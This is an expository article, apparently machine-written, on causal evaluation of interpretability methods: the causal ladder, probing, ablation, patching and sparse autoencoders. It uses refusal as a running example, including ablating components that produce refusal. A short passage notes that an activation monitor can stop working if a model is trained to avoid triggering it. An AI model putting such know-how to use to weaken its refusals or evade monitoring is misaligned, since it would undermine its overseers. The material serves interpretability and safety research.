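# Causal evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods, and which part of a mechanistic explanation each method tests

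## What a causal evaluation of an interpretability method is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the steps the trained network takes from a question to an answer, and interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Its results are often statements such as "this group of neurons makes the model refuse dangerous requests". This is a causal claim because it implies that the model would refuse such requests less often if someone switched the neurons off. A causal evaluation of an interpretability method tests whether the causal claims researchers base on the method are true of the network.

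### Post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability

Most interpretability methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to an existing model without changing its training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, contrast them with intrinsic methods, which need a model whose design supplies part of the explanation. The case for post-hoc methods is largely practical. A court may want an explanation of a decision that a deployed model has already made, banking regulators examine models after a bank has built them, and a method that does not change the model cannot make it perform worse. Critics reply that post-hoc methods often give false explanations, and that nobody should expect to explain a model that was not designed to be explainable.

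Designing a model to be explainable does not settle whether its explanations are correct either. Many language models compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each word draws on the others. Some researchers took these for a built-in explanation, but others who tested the idea reached contradictory conclusions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a current and much more ambitious attempt, the language model Steerling-8B from the developer Guide Labs. A layer just before the output makes each candidate word's score a sum of contributions from concepts, many of them with human-readable labels, plus a separately reported remainder. The developers require the explanation to predict what happens when someone edits a concept. If Δ is the observed change in a word's score after the edit, and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation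 implies in advance, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay below a stated tolerance. The model's average benchmark performance is within roughly 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Its makers do not claim to understand every neuron, and they note that even this design can mislead. A concept labeled "sports" may also carry information about gender. The arithmetic would still predict the effect of editing the concept, but the label would describe the concept wrongly. So a built-in explanation needs testing too, though on fewer points. Nearly all models in use come from ordinary training, and for these only post-hoc methods are available.

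### The network as a causal model

A trained network is a chain of computations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as x and let each layer compute a new vector from the one before:

a₀ = x, aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for l = 1, …, n, y = aₙ

The vectors aₗ are the activations, and y is the output. In a language model, x is the prompt in numerical form and y contains a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In some experiments, y only records whether the model refused. Researchers often rewrite the activations in other coordinates, h = φ(a), hoping that individual entries of h will stand for something a person can name. If φ changes nothing, h is the activations.

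This chain fits the standard mathematical description of cause and effect, the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a set of background variables determined outside the model, a set of variables inside it, a function that computes each inside variable from others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In a network, the layers are the functions and the activations are the inside variables. The background variables are whatever determines the prompt and the random draws the network uses to pick its words. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same notation for networks and symbolic programs. In this notation, a variable may be a whole layer, and an experimenter can read its value on a given input or set it to another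 value.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, stress that one can measure and change every small variable of a network exactly. Scientists who study the weather or the brain have nothing like this access. The paper's authors also concede that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are therefore known already. A list of every multiplication is a complete causal account of the network, but it gives a person no understanding. An evaluation needs to test the short description that someone offers in place of that list.

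The main families of post-hoc method use the values along the chain differently. Input attribution scores each part of the input, such as each word of a prompt, by how much the output depends on it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

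Other methods change the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero, an average or a value from another input. A component is any internal part that can be changed in this way, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a direction in the space of activations or a learned feature. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. Circuit discovery looks for a subset of components and connections that produces a behaviour. A researcher can also write down a short algorithm for the task, match its variables to parts of the network, and test the match with an interchange intervention, which swaps internal values between two inputs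 to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

### The do-operator and the causal ladder

Bareinboim and colleagues explain the do-operator with a game in which two dice are rolled and only their sum X and difference Y are recorded. If the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is zero and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone instead enters 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is still zero one time in six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In a network, do(h = h′) means overwriting h with h′ in the middle of a run and letting the later layers compute as usual.

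Observing and intervening can even lead to opposite conclusions. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one got it. The drug looks effective because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Similarly, an activation in a network may correlate with a behaviour without causing it, because an earlier layer drives both.

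In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges causal questions on three levels, widely known as the causal ladder. Association, P(y | x), concerns how seeing x should change one's belief about y. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens to y if someone brings x about. The counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. A model that can answer questions on one level can answer those below it, but the reverse does not hold. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every causal model, data from one level leave answers on higher levels undetermined. In the drug example, treatment would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, a figure that no clinical trial could measure directly because those patients are already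 dead.

Joshi and colleagues carry the ladder over to networks with the case of refusal, where a model declines to carry out a request. On the first rung a researcher gathers prompts, notes for each whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and asks whether the activations predict which it was:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This alone does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that the model represents refusal there, because the activations may contain the information without any later layer using it.

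On the second rung, the researcher overwrites the activations and compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with the ordinary rate p(y), or with the rate under another intervention. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways might have the same effect. Nor does it show what will happen with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

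The third rung concerns a single run. Suppose the model received the prompt x₀, had activations h₀ and complied with a harmful request. The researcher looks for a value h′ that would have made the model refuse in that same run, so that the output y[h ← h′](x₀) is a refusal. Finding such a value supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

This last question is harder to answer because a language model usually picks each token at random. A researcher who changes an activation and generates the text again sees the effect of the change mixed with the effect of new random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) separates the two by expressing the random draw differently. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which leaves every token's probability unchanged. A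 researcher can then infer noise values that could have produced the original text and run the altered model with the same noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the same three steps of inferring the noise, making the change and computing the new result. Since many noise values fit the original text, the answer is generally a distribution over texts. In the 2024 paper's experiments, comparing sentences with their counterfactual versions in this way showed that common intervention techniques had considerable side effects.

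It is debatable how hard it is to reach the third rung in a network. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching makes the change but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need, so most counterfactual statements in the field are interventional results described in counterfactual language. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal quantity by simulation, and a network's mechanisms are all available. For a single pass with a fixed prompt and no random draw, this second point seems decisive, because rerunning the pass with one activation overwritten gives what that pass would have produced. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when the claim is about something that the code does not contain. For example, "Had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" refers to recognition, so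 somebody must first establish which activations amount to recognition and what else would have been different without it.

### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability. Two are cultural and describe the work of one research community or of the whole field. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow technical use comes from the term "causal mechanism", a function that turns some variables of a model (the causes) into others (the effects). In this sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms, at the level of intermediate activations, that explain at least part of how the model turns input into output. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that only correlate activations with kinds of input.

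Some researchers use a stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. For example, induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue the sequence ABABA with B by searching for an earlier A and attending to what came after it. Finding these heads satisfies the narrow definition, but the stricter one also requires an account of how the network recognises a repeating pair and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

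*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a strict standard, under which a causal-mechanistic explanation must trace the process from cause to effect without gaps. The paper contrasts this with statistical relevance, under which X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y). The first-rung test for refusal uses the same inequality, so a successful probe alone doesn't explain a mechanism. The paper also distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its intermediate steps. For example, two programs can sort every list identically while using different steps. A full mechanistic interpretation therefore makes several causal claims, and evidence for one can leave the others unsettled.

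### Evaluating a model and evaluating a claim about it

A causal evaluation of an interpretability method tests a claim about what causes a given behaviour in a model. An evaluation of a model measures the behaviour itself, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or how many mathematics problems it solves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that capability evaluations typically measure a whole system, which includes prompting strategies, tools and a rule for choosing words as well as the network, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network alone. An explanation can be accurate even if the model performs badly, and a model can refuse nearly every harmful request while the accepted explanation of why it does so is false.

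People confuse evaluating a model with evaluating a claim about how it works partly because both may produce the same number. Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and the refusal rate drops from 95% to 40%. This shows that the altered model is less safe than the original. It supports the claim that the head produces refusal only in combination with other facts, such as how large a drop the claim predicted and whether ablating randomly chosen heads would have lowered the rate as much.

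Causal evaluation tests how accurately an explanation reflects the model, not how useful it is to people. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar separate the two with a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim, which covers usefulness both in simple tasks and in the setting where people will actually use the explanation. They expect a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, because more abstract explanations are usually easier to follow but may reflect the model's behaviour less well.

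## Dividing a mechanistic interpretation into separate claims

Checking a complete mechanistic interpretation means checking every causal step between input and output. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) note in *What's Your Use Case?*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, that people may be unable or unwilling to formulate a detailed causal model of a network, let alone evaluate one. They therefore propose a taxonomy that divides the goal of mechanistic interpretation into separate claims, each of which needs its own method of evaluation.

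### Why divide the explanation at all

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid mechanistic explanation to concern only the network, refer to real entities inside it, trace the causal chain without gaps, and make falsifiable predictions. A researcher can easily meet some of these conditions and miss others. For instance, they might identify real attention heads and correctly predict what happens without them, but not know where the heads get their information.

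A large language model has far too many parts for anyone to hold in mind. Even where a full account of a model is possible, most people have no use for it. For example, a bank that must find out whether its model relies on an applicant's postcode does not need to know how the model handles commas.

Before this proposal, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked researchers to match the type of evaluation to the claim. They compared a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. Reber and colleagues similarly ask that evidence fit causal claims about the network.

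They also want to turn the evaluation criteria into learning objectives. If a claim comes with a test that produces a score, a computer can search for the components or directions that score best, so researchers don't have to guess them. Researchers already train probes this way, adjusting a classifier to minimise its errors on labelled examples. But a good score may come from chance patterns in the data used for the search, so the claim still needs to be tested on separate data.

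The abstract of *What's your Use Case?* on the conference's site adds that the taxonomy is based on the causal hierarchy, another name for the causal ladder. Neither version of the abstract lists the claims. The ladder alone would not provide a list, because claims about different parts of a network can belong on the same rung. "The word *poison* in the prompt makes the model refuse" and "this attention head makes the model refuse" are both claims about interventions, but they need separate tests.

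### How other authors divide the field

There are several other schemes for dividing up interpretability, and most sort methods or research activities. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, classify methods along four dimensions. Causal nature ranges from observing activations to changing them. Phase separates post-hoc methods from those applied during training. Locality ranges from a single neuron to the whole architecture, and comprehensiveness from partial insight to a complete explanation of behaviour. They class activation patching as interventional, local and partial, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as observational and comprehensive. "Comprehensive" reasonably describes an SAE's coverage, since it is meant to find features throughout the model, but even a dictionary of every feature would not show which ones the model uses. Bereska and Gavves see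 the same limit in probes, and they recommend combining methods from several categories.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, think the field should pay more attention to what researchers intervene on. They sort studies by the type of mediator (the component through which the input affects the output) and by how researchers search for it. Whole layers are few enough to test one by one, but hard to interpret. Neurons and attention heads are smaller units that researchers can still list, but many respond to several unrelated things. Directions in activation space tend to be easier to interpret, but they can't all be listed, so researchers usually find them through training, and the result may not be faithful to the original model. Two studies of the same behaviour can therefore reach different explanations just because one looked at heads and the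 other at directions.

A third approach is to divide the work into steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, researchers improve the decomposition or the descriptions. They can also start from a concept, such as truthfulness, and look for components that correspond to it. The paper distinguishes between explaining what makes a component activate and explaining what the component does to later parts of the network. This comes close to a division into claims, since either explanation could be right while the other is wrong.

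In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) draw on the study of the mind to divide the study of a model's internals into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation concerns what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation concerns the operations it performs on those representations. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system: its goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical implementation. Davies and Khakzar's two categories divide the middle level. They treat explanations that only relate inputs to outputs as a separate, "behaviourist" kind, which complements the study of internals. Their semantic category includes both ordinary probes and causal tests of a representation, so it mixes evidence that a model contains some information with evidence that the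 model uses it.

The most recent scheme grades results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose five dimensions of evaluation:

- Attribution faithfulness is the agreement between a method's importance scores and the effects that interventions actually have.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether a finding survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded prompt.
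- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people can understand and use the explanation.

Barez and colleagues also set priorities for testing each method. For an SAE, these include checking how well it reconstructs the activations and whether SAEs trained from different seeds find the same features. For a probe, they include intervening on the direction it found, and for a steering vector, checking for side effects. The paper argues that "No single dimension suffices", but concedes that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources in a large study, and that the choice of metrics and thresholds is partly arbitrary.

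| Classification | What it sorts | Main categories | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Methods | Causal nature, phase, locality, comprehensiveness | Which claim a given result supports |
| Mueller and colleagues | Components that studies treat as causes, and ways to search for them | Layers; neurons and heads; directions. Exhaustive search or optimisation | Methods that change only the input |
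| Sharkey and colleagues | Steps of research | Decompose, describe, validate; or start from a concept and look for components | A separate validation step for each kind of description |
| Davies and Khakzar | Objects of interpretation | Semantic and algorithmic, with input-output explanation apart | Whether the evidence is observational or causal |
| Barez and colleagues | Qualities of a result, with priorities for each method | Faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity, human interpretability | A division of the explanation itself |

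These omissions matter less for the schemes' original purposes. For example, a survey of mediators does not need a theory of input attribution. But someone deciding what to test next in a proposed explanation would have to combine several schemes.

Mueller and colleagues partly do this by tying the standard of success to a study's goal. Whatever the goal, they want the components to be few, to explain a wide range of data and to explain little besides the behaviour in question. If the goal is to explain behaviour to people, the result must also be understandable. If the goal is to check an existing hypothesis, interventions must change the model's behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. If the goal is to find a place to edit the model, performance after the edit matters most, and the editor may not need to understand the components at all. The same result can therefore succeed for one goal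 and fail for another. Mueller and colleagues add that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding.

### Four claims

The working division used from here on is this reference's own. It separates four claims that an explanation of a model's behaviour usually makes:

1. The input claim: a certain part or property of the input affects the output.
2. The information claim: the activations at a certain place carry information about a certain property.
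3. The component claim: certain components produce the behaviour.
4. The algorithm claim: those components carry out a certain series of steps.

Mueller and colleagues raise a question about refusal that shows how the claims differ. When a model refuses a request, it may be responding to the request's toxicity or to something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that responds to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Suppose someone proposes the explanation "the model refuses because it recognises that the request is toxic".

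The input claim is that making a request toxic, while mentioning the same groups, makes refusal more likely. The information claim is that the activations of some layer distinguish toxic requests from harmless ones that mention the same groups. The component claim is that changing those activations changes whether the model refuses. The algorithm claim needs more detail than the original sentence provides. It might be that the network combines several signs of toxicity into one score and refuses when the score passes a threshold, rather than reacting to each sign separately.

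Any of these claims can be false while others are true. For example, a probe may detect toxicity perfectly in a model whose refusals depend on group names, so the information claim is true but the component claim is false. Similarly, an attention head may produce the refusals by detecting group names. The claim "this head produces refusal" is then true, but the label "toxicity head" is wrong. Neither the input claim nor the information claim is mechanistic by itself in the narrow sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

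These claims can overlap, since a component claim that specifies which head feeds which other head is already a rough algorithm. The division also leaves out questions about training, such as why the network learned this way of refusing. Barez and colleagues count stability and human interpretability among their dimensions, but they are not separate claims here because they concern the quality of the evidence or the explanation. For example, findings about inputs or algorithms can be unstable.

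### Why one method is not enough

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists weaknesses in three common methods: attribution methods often rely on a simpler model that imitates the original near one input, probes find correlations without showing that the model uses them, and SAEs only approximate the activations they reconstruct. According to the survey, interventions on internal components partly mitigate these problems, but post-hoc methods in general replace the model's own computation with an approximation. This is less true of ablation and patching, which run the real network with one value changed. They can mislead for a different reason, which a very small network can illustrate.

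The network has one input, x, which is 0 or 1. Three internal units copy it, and the output depends on two of them:

h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = x

y = h₁ OR h₂

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. Without intervention, the network outputs its input, so y = x.

Changing x from 0 to 1 changes y from 0 to 1. This establishes the input claim and completely describes the behaviour, but it doesn't show which units are involved, because a network with the rule y = h₃ would behave the same way.

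A probe can recover x perfectly from each of h₁, h₂ and h₃, so the information claim is true of all three units, although h₃ has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues note that in large networks, too, activations may contain information left over from earlier processing.

Interventions can distinguish h₃ from h₁ and h₂, but only if the researcher chooses them well. When x = 0, setting h₁ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so h₁ can cause the output to be 1. When x = 1, setting h₁ to 0 doesn't change the output, because h₂ is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher also sets h₂ to 0. The same results hold if h₁ and h₂ are swapped. Changing h₃ never affects the output.

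A researcher who uses only the most familiar kind of ablation sets each unit to zero in turn, on an input that produces the behaviour (here x = 1). None of the three ablations changes the output, so h₁ looks as irrelevant as h₃, and the researcher might conclude that none of the units matters. Barez and colleagues give this kind of redundancy as one reason why components that are strictly necessary for a behaviour are hard to find in a real model.

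We can count the possibilities each method leaves open. Suppose the researcher knows that the output y depends only on the three units, but not how. The units have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule for y assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

| Evidence | Rules for y that still fit |
|---|---|
| The values of the units when x = 0 and when x = 1 | 256 |
| Those values, and the output for each input | 64 |
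| All of the above, and the result of setting each unit in turn to 0 when x = 1 | 8 |
| The values and outputs, and the result of setting each unit in turn to 1 when x = 0 | 8 |
| Both sets of interventions | 1 |

Observing the units alone doesn't eliminate any candidate rule, because it gives no information about the output. Recording the output as well shows y for the two combinations that occur naturally, in which all three units are 0 or all three are 1. The other six occur only under intervention. Ablation shows the output for three of them and leaves eight possible rules, including "y is 1 if at least two units are 1" and "y is 1 if any unit is 1". Both of these are false and give h₃ a role it does not have. Setting units to 1 when x = 0 shows the output for the remaining three combinations, so both sets of interventions are needed to eliminate every rule except the correct one.

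The correct rule can be identified here because the network is tiny. Ten such units would have 1,024 combinations of values, and running the network on both inputs and then changing one unit at a time would test only 22 of them. Activations in a language model are also not limited to 0 and 1, so researchers cannot try every combination, and any conclusion about the untested ones depends on assumptions.

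How much of this someone needs to know depends on their goal. Knowing that y = x is enough to predict the toy network's output, but switching the behaviour off requires knowing that there are two working copies of the input and which units hold them.

### Whether partial results add up

The most natural objection to testing claims separately is that the results need not add up to an understanding of the whole. The toy network supports it. Mueller and colleagues measure the influence of a component by its indirect effect, the difference between some measure m of the output in a normal run and the same measure after an intervention:

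IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

Here v is the component's normal value and v′ is the value the researcher substitutes for it. Let m be the output y, let x be 1 and let v′ be 0. The indirect effects of h₁ and h₂ are then each 1 − 1 = 0, but the effect of changing both together is 1 − 0 = 1. The two separate effects add up to zero, even though the output depends only on these two units.

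Reber's later essay, *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, recounts a well-known case from research on language models. The researchers who developed ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, used interventions to trace factual knowledge to particular layers, which then seemed the best layers to edit. Other researchers found that the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit, and a further study found that well-chosen edits at random locations could work just as well. The tracing may have measured something real, but evidence that a layer matters when the model recalls a fact had been used to support a different claim, that the layer is the best place to change the fact.

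Separate results may also fail to combine because they concern different variables. Reber points out that causal inference requires well-defined variables and cannot supply them. "Helpfulness" is one variable, and helpfulness that doesn't increase the legal liability of the model's provider is another. If one team trains a probe for the first and another ablates components and measures the second, both may be right about their own variable, but combining their results would give a false account of how the model produces helpful answers. This seems a more serious problem than missing interactions, because further interventions on the same variables would not reveal it.

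Defenders of partial evaluation can accept all of this and still reply that understanding comes in degrees. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it better. By this standard, a single well-tested claim can be useful. But the definition mentions predicting behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, and a claim tested on one set of prompts does not provide that. The reply works best where the intended use is narrow, as in the bank's question about postcodes.

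Partial tests are also better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. A complete explanation implies each of its claims, so one false claim shows that the explanation needs changing. In the toy network, the observations and single ablations reject 248 of the 256 possible rules, but they cannot determine which of the remaining eight is correct. A test result rules out only the explanations that predict a different result. For example, finding that ablating h₁ has no effect refutes the rule y = h₁, but it is consistent with the rule y = h₁ OR h₂.

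Partial results sometimes add up when researchers test how the parts fit together. Barez and colleagues describe how this happened with induction heads. In a small two-layer model, heads in the first layer write information about each token into the position after it. The induction heads use this information to find what followed the last occurrence of the current token. Ablation supports the claim that induction heads help the model learn from its context. A separate analysis of the circuit shows that they depend on the earlier heads. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as the model gets much better at using its context. Together, these results come close to a full account of the behaviour in that model. The mechanism in larger models is more complicated but follows the same basic principle.

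The induction-head results fit together because they concern the same heads and the same behaviour, and because someone tested the connection between the two kinds of head. Partial evaluation doesn't guarantee either condition. In the later essay, Reber argues that researchers should choose variables people can understand, state their assumptions and accept that they can test only a small part of the possible explanations at a time: "That sliver of real progress beats a mountain of imagined progress every time." This is persuasive as long as researchers don't present the part they tested as the whole explanation. The researcher who ablated the three units one at a time can correctly say that no single unit is necessary when x = 1, but can't conclude from this that the units play no part in the output.

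## Choosing the causal question that the intended use depends on

Few uses of an explanation depend on all four of its claims, so the intended use should guide which claims to test. For example, a team that wants an alarm for toxic requests needs to know where the network carries information about toxicity, but not how it produces refusals.

### From a use to an estimand

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. The estimand is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible answer. Often several explanations fit the results of every experiment a researcher can run. These explanations form an equivalence class, and the researcher can establish at most which class is right, not which explanation within it.

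Take the bank that must find out whether its lending model relies on an applicant's postcode. The use is a decision about whether to keep the model. It depends on an input claim: changing the postcode, while the rest of the application stays the same, changes the model's decisions. If r is the rest of the application and y = 1 means approval, the estimand for two postcodes a and b is

E[ | p(y = 1 | do(postcode = a), r) − p(y = 1 | do(postcode = b), r) | ]

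where E is the average over applicants. The do-operator puts this question on the intervention rung, so the bank has to change postcodes and rerun the model.

### How cleanly a method must separate concepts

Some uses also require a method to separate one concept from others in the activations. Joshi and colleagues specify the minimum degree of identification needed for each of three tasks. Let c be the list of concepts people care about and h the coordinates a method recovers.

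| Task | Minimal degree | How h may relate to c |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | h = Ac + b with an invertible matrix A, so each coordinate may mix all the concepts |
| Steering | Blockwise | Coordinates may mix concepts, but only within a group of related ones |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Each coordinate stands for one concept, up to order and scale |

The requirements differ because the weights that read a concept from the activations are generally not the direction that changes that concept alone. Suppose two activations encode two concepts as h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂. Then c₁ = h₁ − h₂, so a linear classifier with weights (1, −1) reads the first concept perfectly, although h₁ mixes it with the second. Adding those same weights to the activations to strengthen c₁ raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so c₁ rises by 2 and c₂ falls by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises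 c₁ by 1 and leaves c₂ unchanged.

Whether the side effect matters depends on the task. If c₁ is politeness and c₂ is formality, someone who wants friendlier answers may not mind changing both. But if c₁ and c₂ are two facts about the same person, an edit that changes both has failed. Joshi and colleagues treat the pairing as a proposal, and list as an open question which degree is the weakest that suffices in practice for steering or editing.

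### What four uses require

A monitor reads a model's activations h while it runs and raises an alarm when some property is present. Its classifier g must be right often enough, P(g(h) = c) ≥ 1 − ε, where c is whether the property is present, ε is the error rate users can tolerate, and the probability is over the inputs the monitor will receive in use. This requires only that the activations be associated with the property, so the monitor can work even if the model never uses the property. The monitor may not even need the activations, if a classifier that reads only the text works equally well. Association is no longer enough if someone trains the model to avoid triggering the alarm, because that training may break the association the classifier relies on.

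Steering requires that the distribution p(y | do(h := h + αv)) move in the desired direction as the strength α grows, and that the answers remain fluent and relevant. The vector v need not be the variable the model uses for the concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that v may combine several concepts, may be one of many vectors that work, and may rely on shortcuts. If a product only needs a more cheerful tone, v only has to work on the kinds of prompt the product receives. The steering result does not support the much stronger claim that the model "has an honesty variable".

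Editing stored knowledge usually means changing the weights θ, so the relevant distribution is p(y | do(θ = θ′)). If an edit changes the model's answer about who runs a company, the model should also give the new name when a user rewords the question, and answers that follow from it should change too. Unrelated facts should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which edited models returned to the old answer when the question was paraphrased, and they note that separate edits do not combine well. A narrow correction needs only the weaker claim that the edit changes the answers to one list of questions and preserves the answers to another. As the ROME case showed, an edit can succeed even if it is not made where the model normally looks up the fact.

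Predicting behaviour on new inputs depends on transportability, which concerns when a causal relationship found in one setting holds in another. The estimand is the behaviour averaged over the new inputs, and an explanation predicts it only if the same mechanism operates there and no other pathway takes over. A team that can sample the new inputs can instead run the model on the sample and record what it does. An explanation is needed when no sample exists, as with jailbreaks nobody has written yet. Joshi and colleagues' pairing does not cover this use, and no single degree of identification would fit it, because the degree needed depends on how the new inputs differ from the old.

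### What each family of methods estimates

Joshi and colleagues compare the question researchers usually want a method to answer with the quantity it estimates. The table follows their account and adds the rung of the causal ladder.

| Family | Usual question | What it estimates | Evidence and rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which parts of the input are responsible for this output? | Sensitivity of the output near one input, or each part's contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Gradients or artificial changes to the input; association |
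| Probing | Does the model represent this concept? | Whether a linear boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it | Labelled examples; association |
| Patching, causal tracing and circuit analysis | Which components alone produce the behaviour? | The effect on the output of replacing internal values | Controlled changes; intervention |
| SAEs and other decompositions | What are the basic units of representation? | The factors that best meet a training objective, such as accurate reconstruction with few active features | Reconstruction error; association |
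| Methods with stated identifiability conditions | Which directions or features correspond to given variables? | Those variables, up to an equivalence class, if the assumptions hold | Association or intervention, depending on the method |

The last family includes distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in activation space that act as a variable in a proposed algorithm and tests them by intervention. It also includes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. With enough variety in the pairs, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts up to order and scale, but they cannot separate concepts that always change together in the data, such as sentiment and topic. Someone who wants to use a recovered concept to steer a model still has to test it by intervention.

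The rung for input attribution is debatable. Joshi and colleagues consistently call its evidence associational, but in the same paper they count changing a prompt as an intervention. Some attribution methods run the network on altered inputs, and since the researcher controls the whole input, these runs are interventions too. The more serious limit is that the result holds only near one input and relative to a baseline the researcher chose.

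### Rung mismatches and identification gaps

Evidence can fall short of a claim in two ways, which Joshi and colleagues call a rung mismatch and an identification gap. In a rung mismatch, the evidence comes from a lower rung than the claim. Suppose a probe detects refusal with 95% accuracy, and a developer takes this as proof that changing activations along the probe's direction will control refusal. Testing the probe on more labelled prompts would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it would not show how changing the activations affects refusal.

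In an identification gap, the evidence comes from the right rung but fits several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal case, which is the earlier toy network without its idle third unit. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is A OR B. A common test of a proposed circuit sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit, or applying any other rule of simplicity, still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, because the two units are interchangeable. But when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 turns the output on. A circuit with only one of the units cannot account for the effect of the other, so only the circuit with both units explains the results.

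The paper takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. It argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than statistical errors like this one. For example, the effect of patching a component has one correct value, since the researcher knows both the network and the change. But that value does not establish that the component is the only place where the mechanism is located, because patching another component might have the same effect.

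Fixing a rung mismatch requires a different kind of experiment. For an identification gap, the *Dead Salmons* paper recommends more varied interventions when several pathways can each produce the behaviour, and a narrower set of admissible explanations when many predictive models fit the same data. Repeating the original test on more prompts reduces noise, but all three circuits in the two-unit network would still pass it.

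### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same methods on two uses, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. It covered two layers in each of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of SAE features. The methods were given 144 training examples per concept. Another language model wrote the half that express the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half, which are ordinary responses. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

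The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any is 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score the method.

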